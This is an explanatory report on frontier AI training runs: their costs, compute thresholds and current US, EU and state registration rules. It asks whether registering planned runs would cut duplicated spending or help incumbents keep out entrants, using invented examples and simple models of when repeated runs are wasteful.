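# Whether registering planned frontier AI training runs would reduce duplicated spending or entrench incumbents

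## What a planned frontier training run is and what registering it could mean

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model near the current limit of general capability. It uses a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies can afford one. Several laws and proposals would have developers tell a government or the public about their largest runs in advance, usually for safety reasons. Registration could also affect spending, because rival companies pay for models that do much the same things. If each could see what the others were planning, some might drop a run that only repeated a competitor's. But registration could help companies that already sell frontier models keep newcomers out. The outcome depends heavily on what registration means, because people use the word for rules with very different effects.

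### From small experiments to a finished model

A language model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training means adjusting those numbers. Developers first train many small models, changing the mix of data or the design of the network, and measure how performance improves as the models grow. These trends, which researchers call scaling laws, are regular enough that cheap runs give a fair idea of how an expensive one will turn out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that before the final run developers also generate synthetic data, which is training text written by other models, and train models that they never release.

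In pre-training, which comes next, the model works through an enormous body of text and other data, and after each batch the chips adjust the parameters to make its predictions a little less wrong. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, so the developer trains it further in a stage called post-training. The developer may show the model chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored and whatever scored well is strengthened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more computing power in initial training still helps. This makes it hard to say where a "run" ends. A developer can keep training one pre-trained model for a long time and sell several products built on it, so whoever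 writes a registration rule has to decide how much of that training to count.

Six months before a training run starts, a developer knows some parts of its plan much better than others. It has to secure chips, buildings and electricity early. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion. Late buyers pay more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the AI developer Anthropic blamed an operating loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost it significantly more than its multi-year deals. So a developer books computing capacity long in advance and schedules the large run on it.

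Developers settle the training recipe later, since continuing experiments can change the data or the design. The length of a run is also limited. Epoch AI reasons that chips and training methods keep improving, so beyond some point it is better to start later with better ones than to run for longer. A developer filing a notice six months ahead could therefore give the date, the place and the rough amount of computation with some confidence, but could say much less about what the finished model will be able to do.

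### What runs cost and who pays

Estimates of a run's cost go out of date quickly. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that hardware and energy cost $40 million for the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It finds that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and projects a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Costs seem to have risen a little more slowly since GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and shows the costliest run at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, whereas the older trend would have given about eighteen times. But developers publish little about their biggest models, so the costliest run may have cost more than the chart shows.

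Their total spending on compute (computing power) is far larger. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went on serving customers and most went on research and development.

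A register of final training runs would leave out most of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if one family of models with very uncertain costs is excluded, but final runs are a small share of spending in all three estimates.

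Denain and Wu also infer that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer from the frontier could get similar results for a fraction of the original cost. That competitor should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs and less on experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, so the evidence from three companies is largely inconclusive.

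The cost of a training run can mean the resources used during the run or the purchase price of the chips. The $40 million for GPT-4 covers energy and the value that the chips lost during the run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying those chips took about $800 million. A developer that cancels a run still owns its chips, or still owes rent on them, and will use them for something else. The saving is real only if that other use is worth more than the cancelled run. A newcomer with no chips has to raise the larger sum or rent chips before it can start.

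Investors and lenders fund much of this spending. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan's report on its filing to sell shares. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. When the company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, it was earning less than $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the project. Lenders were willing to lend against revenue that did not yet exist, but it is harder to say whether they would do the same for an unknown company.

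Epoch AI counted only five developers at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. These five are the incumbents in this report, meaning developers that already sell models at or near the frontier. An entrant is a developer that does not yet sell such models but is trying to. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. An entrant could still obtain chips, since Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute is probably used for something other than frontier development.

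### Compute thresholds

A rule about frontier runs must define which runs it covers. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much computation it intends to use. A rule can therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

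In money, that depends on the chips. Denain and Wu use a simple conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Pre-training with 10^26 FLOP would cost between about $120 million and $560 million, assuming chips that peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second, achieve 15% to 35% of that peak, and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. Newer chips do the same work for less, so a fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to cross every year.

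The number of training runs above a fixed compute threshold rises over time. In data from Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The group extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the threshold stayed the same, a rule that covered one developer at first would soon cover companies well behind the frontier. Lawmakers can raise the threshold to exempt them, but the number of models above higher thresholds is also growing rapidly.

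### Four rules under one name

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a registry as a central database of information about particular products, services, technologies or economic actors. Its examples from other industries show that a register can support permission requirements and the exclusion of rivals, as well as record information. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, suppliers register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, but they need special authorisation for substances of high concern. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registers of drugs and their makers, which support both approval before sale and temporary exclusive rights to make new drugs.

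An invented case helps to distinguish them. Developer A, an incumbent, plans to spend $2 billion on a training run that will start in six months. That is more than any public estimate for a single run, but a fifth of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. At $2 an hour, it buys a billion chip-hours, or more than 400,000 chips running for a hundred days. That is about a quarter of the capacity that Epoch AI calculates for OpenAI's data centres. Developer B, another incumbent, plans a similar run for the same customers. Developer C is an entrant raising money for its first run above the threshold. Without a register, B knows only what it can learn about A's plan from gossip, the press and the sight of new data centres.

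Suppose first that the law requires a confidential notice to government. A tells an agency the date, place and amount of computation of its planned run, and B files a similar form. The agency can now see two similar runs coming, but B learns nothing about A. C has one more form to fill in. Unless officials pass something on or publish totals, this rule has no obvious way to change what B spends. The proposal by McKernon and colleagues is of this general type, with largely confidential entries and no licence. It would also have developers file before they release a model rather than before they train it, so both $2 billion runs would be over by the time A and B filed.

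Under a public notice rule, B can read the same form. B learns that A will start in six months, roughly how big the run is, and its purpose if the form asks for one, but not A's recipe. B can still go ahead, cancel, wait and copy what works, or aim its model at a different kind of customer. It may also start sooner and spend more to avoid falling behind, and the rule itself does not push it towards the cheaper choices. C can also read the notices and look for a gap that A and B have left, but two much richer companies can read C's own notice and learn its plans. Both this rule and the confidential one create notice registers, which record a planned run and give the filer no right against anyone.

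Under a permit system, a developer needs official approval before it starts a run. What B learns about A's plans depends on whether the agency publishes applications. B may keep experimenting, hiring and booking chips while it waits, but it may not begin the run until its own application is approved. Unless the agency limits how many runs it allows, A's approval doesn't count against B, so if both meet the conditions, both runs go ahead and the duplication remains. A hundred-day run that uses $2 billion of chip time uses $20 million a day, so a month's delay leaves $600 million of chip time to fill with other work. A and B can fill it by serving customers and running experiments, but C may have no customers to serve or experiments to run.

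Only an exclusive priority claim lets one developer's filing block another's planned run. The first to register gets the exclusive right to a defined kind of run for a set time, perhaps on condition that it proves its progress by set dates. If A files first, B learns that A has the claim and what it covers. B cannot go ahead with the run it had planned, but it can make one that falls outside the definition, buy a licence if A will sell one, or wait for the claim to expire. How many developers the claim blocks depends on how it defines the run. "General-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP" would stop B, C and nearly everyone else at the frontier, whereas a narrow description of A's own design would stop hardly anybody. B might also register first, in which case A would face the same restrictions.

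Even a broad claim would save only part of what B spends. By the time A files, B has paid for much of its preparatory research and probably holds the chips under multi-year contracts. The saving is at most the value of the chip time that the run would have used.

### Spending and entry

For each rule, we need to know whether B would spend less on repeating A's work and whether C could still enter. The answers don't depend simply on how strict the rule is. A broad exclusive claim could eliminate most of the cost of B's run but also shut C out. A permit could leave B's spending unchanged, or increase it, and still force C out if C's investors won't fund the wait. A public notice could help C find a neglected market but lead A and B, each now certain that the other is going ahead, to spend more than they had planned.

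The two outcomes also conflict, because B's run is an attempt to win A's customers, however closely it resembles A's run. If B drops it, B saves the cost of a second attempt, but customers lose whatever B would have done better or sold for less. That loss would not be small. Anthropic told prospective investors that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price-cutting may be behind this.

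## What AI registration laws and proposals require before training

Almost all the AI registration rules that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed are notice registers, which give the filer no rights. Few of them apply to planned training runs. A US executive order did, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the draft rule to implement it never became final. The European Union's AI Act can require notice before training starts, depending on what the developer knows at the time. New York opened a register in November 2026 that requires developers to identify themselves but not to say what they plan to train.

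| Rule | What triggers it | When the developer files | Who can read the filing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Training above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | While a run is planned or under way | Federal government | Those of the Defense Production Act |
| US Commerce Department draft rule (2024, never final) | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | Commerce Department, in confidence | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the same Act |
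| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that the model will cross it | European Commission, which publishes a list of models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for revenue above $500 million | No filing before training; a public report by the time of release | Public, with some reports for the state only | Up to $1 million per violation |
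| New York RAISE Act, register | Training above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | State office, which publishes a list of developers | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees |

### American rules for planned runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closest to a register of planned runs. It required companies to report any "ongoing or planned" training of models above the threshold to the federal government. They also had to describe how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft and tampering, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

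The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), written while the order was in force, traces such rules to a fear that frontier models could help people make cyber or even biological weapons. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) calls the order's directives to industry minimal. Developers mostly had to tell the government about large training runs and disclose test results, and the order did not specify which tests to conduct.

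In September 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any run above 10^26 FLOP that they had carried out or planned to carry out within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

All three developers in the invented case would have had to report. On the same assumptions about chips as before, developer A's $2 billion run uses between 5 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, well over the threshold. A would have included it in its next quarterly report, about six months before training, and B would have done the same for its similar run. The draft had no revenue test that would have exempted C, the entrant. The department would therefore have learned of several similar runs before they began, but it intended to keep the reports confidential.

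The department had not finalised the rule when Trump rescinded the order behind it.

### Europe's two-week deadline

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Pre-training on that scale costs roughly $12 million to $56 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and Belfield gives its training compute as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold but far below the American one.

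Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives the developer at most two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers included the earlier date because training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In guidelines issued in 2025, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before they start the main pre-training run.

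The filing date therefore depends on what the developer knows. A has already sized and scheduled its run, so its two weeks to file would seem to begin months before training. A developer that starts with a modest run and keeps extending it could honestly file much later. Developers also have some room to choose when to file, since outsiders can't easily tell when a company became sure of its plans.

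The developer has to disclose little in the notice. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold, and it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The developer does not have to explain its training methods or commercial plans, and it can start training without waiting for approval. The duties that come with systemic risk are substantial, however. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

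It is uncertain what B could learn from this. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. If it listed planned models promptly, the list would work a little like a public notice. But the Act sets no deadline for listing a model, and a model's name reveals little about what it is for.

### State laws that mostly start at release

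California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases it, but none has to announce a planned run. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

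Other states have copied much of this. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027 and adds independent audits.

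National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the version of the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers based on the cost of computation, and that legislators had already agreed to use revenue instead. Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

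The computing threshold in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer can't stay under it by moving computation from pre-training to post-training. The Act's stated purpose is to give the government and the public timely and accurate information about catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds.

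New York, unlike California, has a register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law that creates it, forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer must file the statement and pay its share of the office's running costs, but the section does not require it to obtain approval. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the online portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January.

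The statement must give the developer's name, its offices, its main owners and three people for officials to contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one lists only those who own at least half. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes hands. A new $2 billion training run changes none of the required details, so a developer that had already registered could start one without filing again until its renewal was due.

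B would see A's name on the state's public list, but could have guessed that A was on it. C would not have to register, and so would not appear on the list, until its revenue and that of any affiliated companies together passed $500 million in a calendar year. If C trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP before then, it still has to publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

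The register could expand to cover planned runs, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and officials might read that as permission to ask about them. A developer would probably object that the section's other items cover only the company's identity and contact details. For now, the closest the New York law comes to requiring advance information is a summary that large developers send the state every three months, assessing catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The summary could reveal a powerful model before its release, but not before its training, and officials must restrict access to it.

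The Act's section on the register sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed, for failing to file or to correct false information. Chip Dispatch reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but those come from a different section, which covers large developers that fail to publish or transmit documents the Act requires. A court might decide that a disclosure statement is such a document and apply the larger fines to a developer that didn't file one, but even those are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

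### Proposals for national registries

Researchers have mostly proposed confidential registers of models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments know only what AI companies choose to disclose. They wanted a register to cover models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would have to give a secure government office each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive entries would be removal from the register, which would make the model illegal to deploy or use. Customers could ask to see evidence of registration.

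The proposal's stated goal is to identify who is training the most sophisticated models, but its main legal effect is at deployment. A developer can hardly describe the known capabilities of a model it hasn't trained yet, so officials would probably get full entries only after the training run.

Hadfield and her co-authors also chose secrecy deliberately. A draft of the EU's AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database, and they replied that protecting some commercial details encourages innovation. Their concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but secrecy leaves rivals knowing no more about each other's plans than before.

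McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, turned the idea of registration into a detailed design. An entry would list the computation used in training and post-training, the amount and source of the data, the hardware, the model's architecture in outline, its security and any test results. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and those who failed to comply would pay a percentage of annual turnover. They could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones. The design is meant to monitor the technology, help enforce rules on particular models, provide a basis for new rules and build expertise in government. McKernon and colleagues also expect the data to improve forecasts of frontier development. Officials might then infer that several companies were converging on similar models, but only from models that were already finished.

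In 2026 Hadfield returned to the proposal and explained how much power it could give the government without requiring licences. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to verify that a model was registered, and software might check the registration every time a customer's program called the model. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend registrations and quickly halt deployment. A suspension would stop a developer from earning money on its model but would not recover the cost of training it.

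Hadfield also observed that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI, while China already registered algorithms and chatbots. New York's register partly fills that gap, although it records much less than Hadfield wants.

### From notice to approval

Belfield's proposal is the one that deals directly with planned runs. It would first require developers to notify the government before a frontier run. As models become more capable and the risks rise, regulators could also require a risk assessment. The developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already produce safety cases. The developer's case would cover the model's expected capabilities, data security and testing plans, and independent assessors could comment on it.

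Eventually the notice could become a permit. Belfield suggests that regulators could approve training runs in advance, as they do certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches, and refuse permission unless they were assured that the risks were low. Authorities would halt a run that broke the rules, including one the developer hadn't reported, and might impose sanctions on the developer and the data centre. Governments could also make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on taking part, which would be a much stronger sanction than a fine because developers can't train frontier models without those chips.

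Belfield expects the burden to be light because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, perhaps once or twice a year each, and they already assess risks when they plan them. This does not settle whether the burden would be light for C. The test Belfield describes covers only safety, so it would not stop B from repeating A's run. However, the regulator would know about both runs before the companies spent the money, whereas a register of finished models would inform it only afterwards.

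### Disclosure of methods and review before release

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a federal framework under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that it is meant to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work. Because the framework covers how developers do their research, it might capture some experiments that a register of final runs would miss, but information about methods would not provide a schedule of planned runs.

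The White House, meanwhile, was close to finalizing a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before their public release, Hess (2026) reported in late July in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. It was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether companies could really decline. Because the review would take place after training, it would come too late to save the cost of a run, whereas a refusal under Belfield's preapproval would come before the developer had used the chip time.

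### No rule gives the first filer a right

The stated reasons for these laws and proposals are national security, catastrophic risk, enforcement of other laws and the government's ignorance of what companies are building. None of them is meant to avoid duplicated spending. None lets the first developer to register exclude others, and McKernon and colleagues reject even a licensing requirement. The exclusive priority claim is a hypothetical extension of AI registration, so any evidence about how it would work must come from other fields.

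Exclusive rights were once a normal part of registration. Hadfield describes how medieval rulers gave guilds the sole right to engage in particular trades, recorded in a royal charter, and how the guilds kept lists of the people allowed to work. The system controlled entry and divided the gains between the members and the ruler. A critic of exclusive training rights would fear something similar.

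Belfield also sketches a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier runs jointly, beginning with a pilot and later absorbing the remaining projects. Among the published proposals, this comes closest to a plan for fewer rival runs, though it is not a register. Belfield lists legitimacy, security, safety and less misuse first among its advantages. Fewer separate projects would presumably also mean fewer duplicate runs, but the saving would come from merging the developers, not from rewarding whichever filed first.

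Turning an existing register into a priority system would require a rule granting exclusivity and someone to decide whether one developer's planned run repeats another's. Current filings lack the information needed for that decision. New York collects names, addresses and owners. The European notice is mostly an estimate of computation, and two runs of the same size can produce very different models. The registries that Hadfield and McKernon propose would hold far more detail about data and design, but developers would supply it after training.

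## When duplicated training spending is wasteful

Duplicated spending is money that two or more developers spend to get substantially the same result. It is wasteful when the additional attempt costs more than it adds for society, but a lot of spending that looks repetitive is worthwhile by that standard. Developer B's $2 billion run might succeed where developer A's fails. It might also lower prices by giving customers a second model to choose from, or teach B enough to use other developers' discoveries.

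### Several attempts at one goal

Suppose several developers are trying to train a model that can run a company's accounts without supervision, and nobody knows whether it will work. One success is worth V to society and a second adds nothing. Each run succeeds with probability p, whatever happens to the others. The nth run then makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other n − 1 all fail, so it adds:

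p × (1 − p)^(n−1) × V

Suppose each training run costs $2 billion and has a 40% chance of success, and a success is worth $20 billion. The first run adds an expected $8 billion. The second helps only in the 60% of cases where the first fails, so it adds $4.8 billion. The third adds $2.88 billion. The fourth is the first wasteful run, because it adds only $1.73 billion, less than it costs. If a second developer cancelled its run because it resembled the first developer's, society would save $2 billion but lose an expected $4.8 billion.

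These numbers are invented. A higher chance of success makes duplication more wasteful. If p is 0.9, the first run adds $18 billion and the second adds only $1.8 billion, so even the second is wasteful. Scaling laws make some runs fairly predictable, particularly larger versions of models that already work. Two such runs aimed at the same goal are more likely to be wasteful than two runs that each have a low chance of success.

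Runs can also fail for the same reasons, because developers read the same papers, hire one another's researchers and train on much of the same text. Suppose every run depends on one shared idea, which is sound with probability q. If it is sound, each run succeeds with probability r. The nth run then adds q × r × (1 − r)^(n−1) × V. A single run has a 40% chance of success in every column below, but the value of later runs varies widely.

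| Run | Independent attempts | Shared idea probably sound (q = 0.8, r = 0.5) | Shared idea as likely wrong as right (q = 0.5, r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Second | $4.8 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Third | $2.88 billion | $2 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Fourth | $1.73 billion | $1 billion | $0.06 billion |

In the last column, B's run is already wasteful. When A's run fails, it's usually because the idea was wrong, so B's fails too. But if B's method worked only in cases where A's didn't, B's run would add the full $8 billion. To judge whether B's run is worth having, someone would need to know how much the two methods differ, which current filings don't show.

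B could also wait and train only if A fails. There is a 40% chance that A succeeds and B never has to spend its $2 billion, which saves $0.8 billion on average. But there is also a 24% chance that A fails and B succeeds, in which case the result arrives at least a hundred days late. If the attempts are independent, waiting is better for society unless the delay would cut the value of success by more than about $3.3 billion, or a sixth. B would calculate this differently, since it counts any customers it takes from A as a gain.

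### Competing products

A second success adds no value in the formula. That is reasonable for a scientific discovery but not for a product, because two developers with equally good models have to compete on price.

The leading developers do seem to compete hard. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that these developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until nobody makes an economic profit. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in roughly twenty months. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give a later example. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and its more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 when it came out about eight months later. Competition can't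 explain the whole decline, since chips and models also became more efficient, but a developer with no competitors would have had less reason to pass those savings on.

However, society gains less from lower prices than customers do. Suppose A alone sells 10 billion units of work a year at $1 each, and each unit costs it $0.40 to provide. B arrives with an equivalent model, the price falls to $0.70 and customers buy 13 billion units. They save $3 billion on work they were already buying, but that money moves to them from developers. Society gains from the extra 3 billion units. If customers value those at $0.85 each on average, the gain is $0.45 a unit after the $0.40 cost, or $1.35 billion a year.

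At that rate, B's run would take about eighteen months to justify its $2 billion cost, but its benefit may end sooner. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, and by then other models would be keeping prices down anyway. So B's run could save customers billions and still be wasteful by the strict definition.

The extra use could be much larger than in this example. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarises an interview with Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, who described cutting the price of the company's Opus model when version 4.5 came out. Customers had been using a cheaper, weaker model for work that needed Opus. After the cut, consumption rose far more than the lower price alone seemed to warrant, although customers were also getting a better model.

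### Repeating work in order to learn

B may have to repeat some of A's work to understand it. Denain and Wu list several ways in which ideas spread from leading developers, including publications, rumours, training on a leading model's output, studying the model's behaviour, and learning that something is possible. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But if B hears a rumour that A got good results from a new mix of data, B learns only what to test and still has to run the tests. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity, and companies build much of it by doing their own research.

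The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of cheap imitation. It trained its V3 model for just over $5 million in 2024, and Goldstein and Salib say V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that the GPT-4 figure also leaves out earlier research, and that anyone can now produce a model like V3 for about $5 million. "Anyone" is too strong, because a company would still need people who know how to train a large model.

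Followers' budgets suggest that this knowledge is expensive. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so both smaller companies had good reason to economise. Yet both spent most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. Some of that work was probably original research and some may have been waste, and the totals don't show how much was each. But neither company had found a way to copy the frontier without running many experiments.

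The same applies to C, the entrant. If its first large run produces a model no better than last year's best, customers gain little directly, but C gains a trained team and a model to show investors. Whether the run was wasteful depends on whether C goes on to compete, and nobody can know that when C files its notice.

### Which parts of a budget a notice could save

A notice, like an exclusive claim, could save at most the chip time of the cancelled run, which is a small part of a developer's budget. Epoch AI has broken down the costs of Anthropic, using somewhat speculative figures from press reports, and of MiniMax and Z.ai, using their share-sale documents.

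| Developer and period | Total costs | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff and other costs | Final runs, as a rough share of total costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% | 4% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% | 10% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% | 7% |

The last column multiplies each company's research compute by Denain and Wu's estimate of the share that went to final runs. They have no estimate for Anthropic, so its row uses OpenAI's 2024 share. The periods for the other two companies don't match exactly. Even so, a developer that cancelled all its final runs would apparently save no more than about a tenth of its costs.

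Those estimates, published in March 2026, are the latest to separate final runs from experiments. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending has grown since the period they cover, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Research has kept its large share. Serving customers took about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the share Downing reported for the first half of 2026, though the two sources may separate research from serving differently.

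**Final runs.** These are the one item that a notice addresses directly, if B learns of A's plan early enough to cancel.

**Experiments.** Rivals almost certainly repeat many of one another's experiments, because they keep results private and have little reason to announce failures. If developer A finds that a method doesn't work and developer B spends $50 million to learn the same thing, B's spending is wasteful unless the test taught it something else. A notice six months before the final run comes too late to prevent most of this duplication. A would have to give notice before doing its experiments, when it didn't yet know what it was going to train.

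**Data.** Copying data costs almost nothing, so paying twice to create it is often wasteful. Korinek and Vipra describe developers turning to proprietary and synthetic data as good public text runs out. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now depends mostly on virtual environments in which a model practises hard tasks and checks its answers. If A and B each hire engineers to build the same practice version of an accounting program, one of them has paid for something it could have copied. A second licence fee is different because it is income for the publisher. Much of the data has to be ready before training begins, so a notice would prevent little of this duplicated spending either.

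**Staff.** Having two teams solve the same problem is wasteful, because either could have been working on something else. But part of the wage bill is only a transfer to researchers. Korinek and Vipra note that expertise takes years to acquire, so in the short run competition for researchers mostly raises their pay. If B cancelled one run, it would probably give its team another project rather than dismiss them.

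**Data centres.** B's data centre doesn't duplicate A's the way its data might, because a chip can do only one job at a time. If B cancels its run, the chips become free for other work. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to place its workloads on different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. Rao said this lets the company move capacity between model development, internal use and serving customers. Data centres can also change users. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

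The freed chips could therefore be worth a lot, but only if there is demand for them. According to Forlini, Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company is committed to those costs while its customers can leave at any time. The chips also would not necessarily go to customers. Rao said Anthropic will not let its compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes customers harder to serve. A developer with a similar policy might cancel one training run and use the chips for another, or for more experiments, and its total spending would not fall.

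Some contracts do allow early cancellation. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found one in SpaceX's share-sale documents under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, but either company can cancel with ninety days' notice. A developer with that kind of lease who learned of a rival's run six months ahead could drop its own and stop paying for the chips. SpaceX would still have the data centre and would look for another tenant.

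### Whether one developer would be cheapest

All of this treats each run separately. A broader argument is that AI models are a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. If training a model costs $2 billion and serving everyone costs another $5 billion, one developer can do both for $7 billion. Two developers that each train an equivalent model need $9 billion, however they divide the customers.

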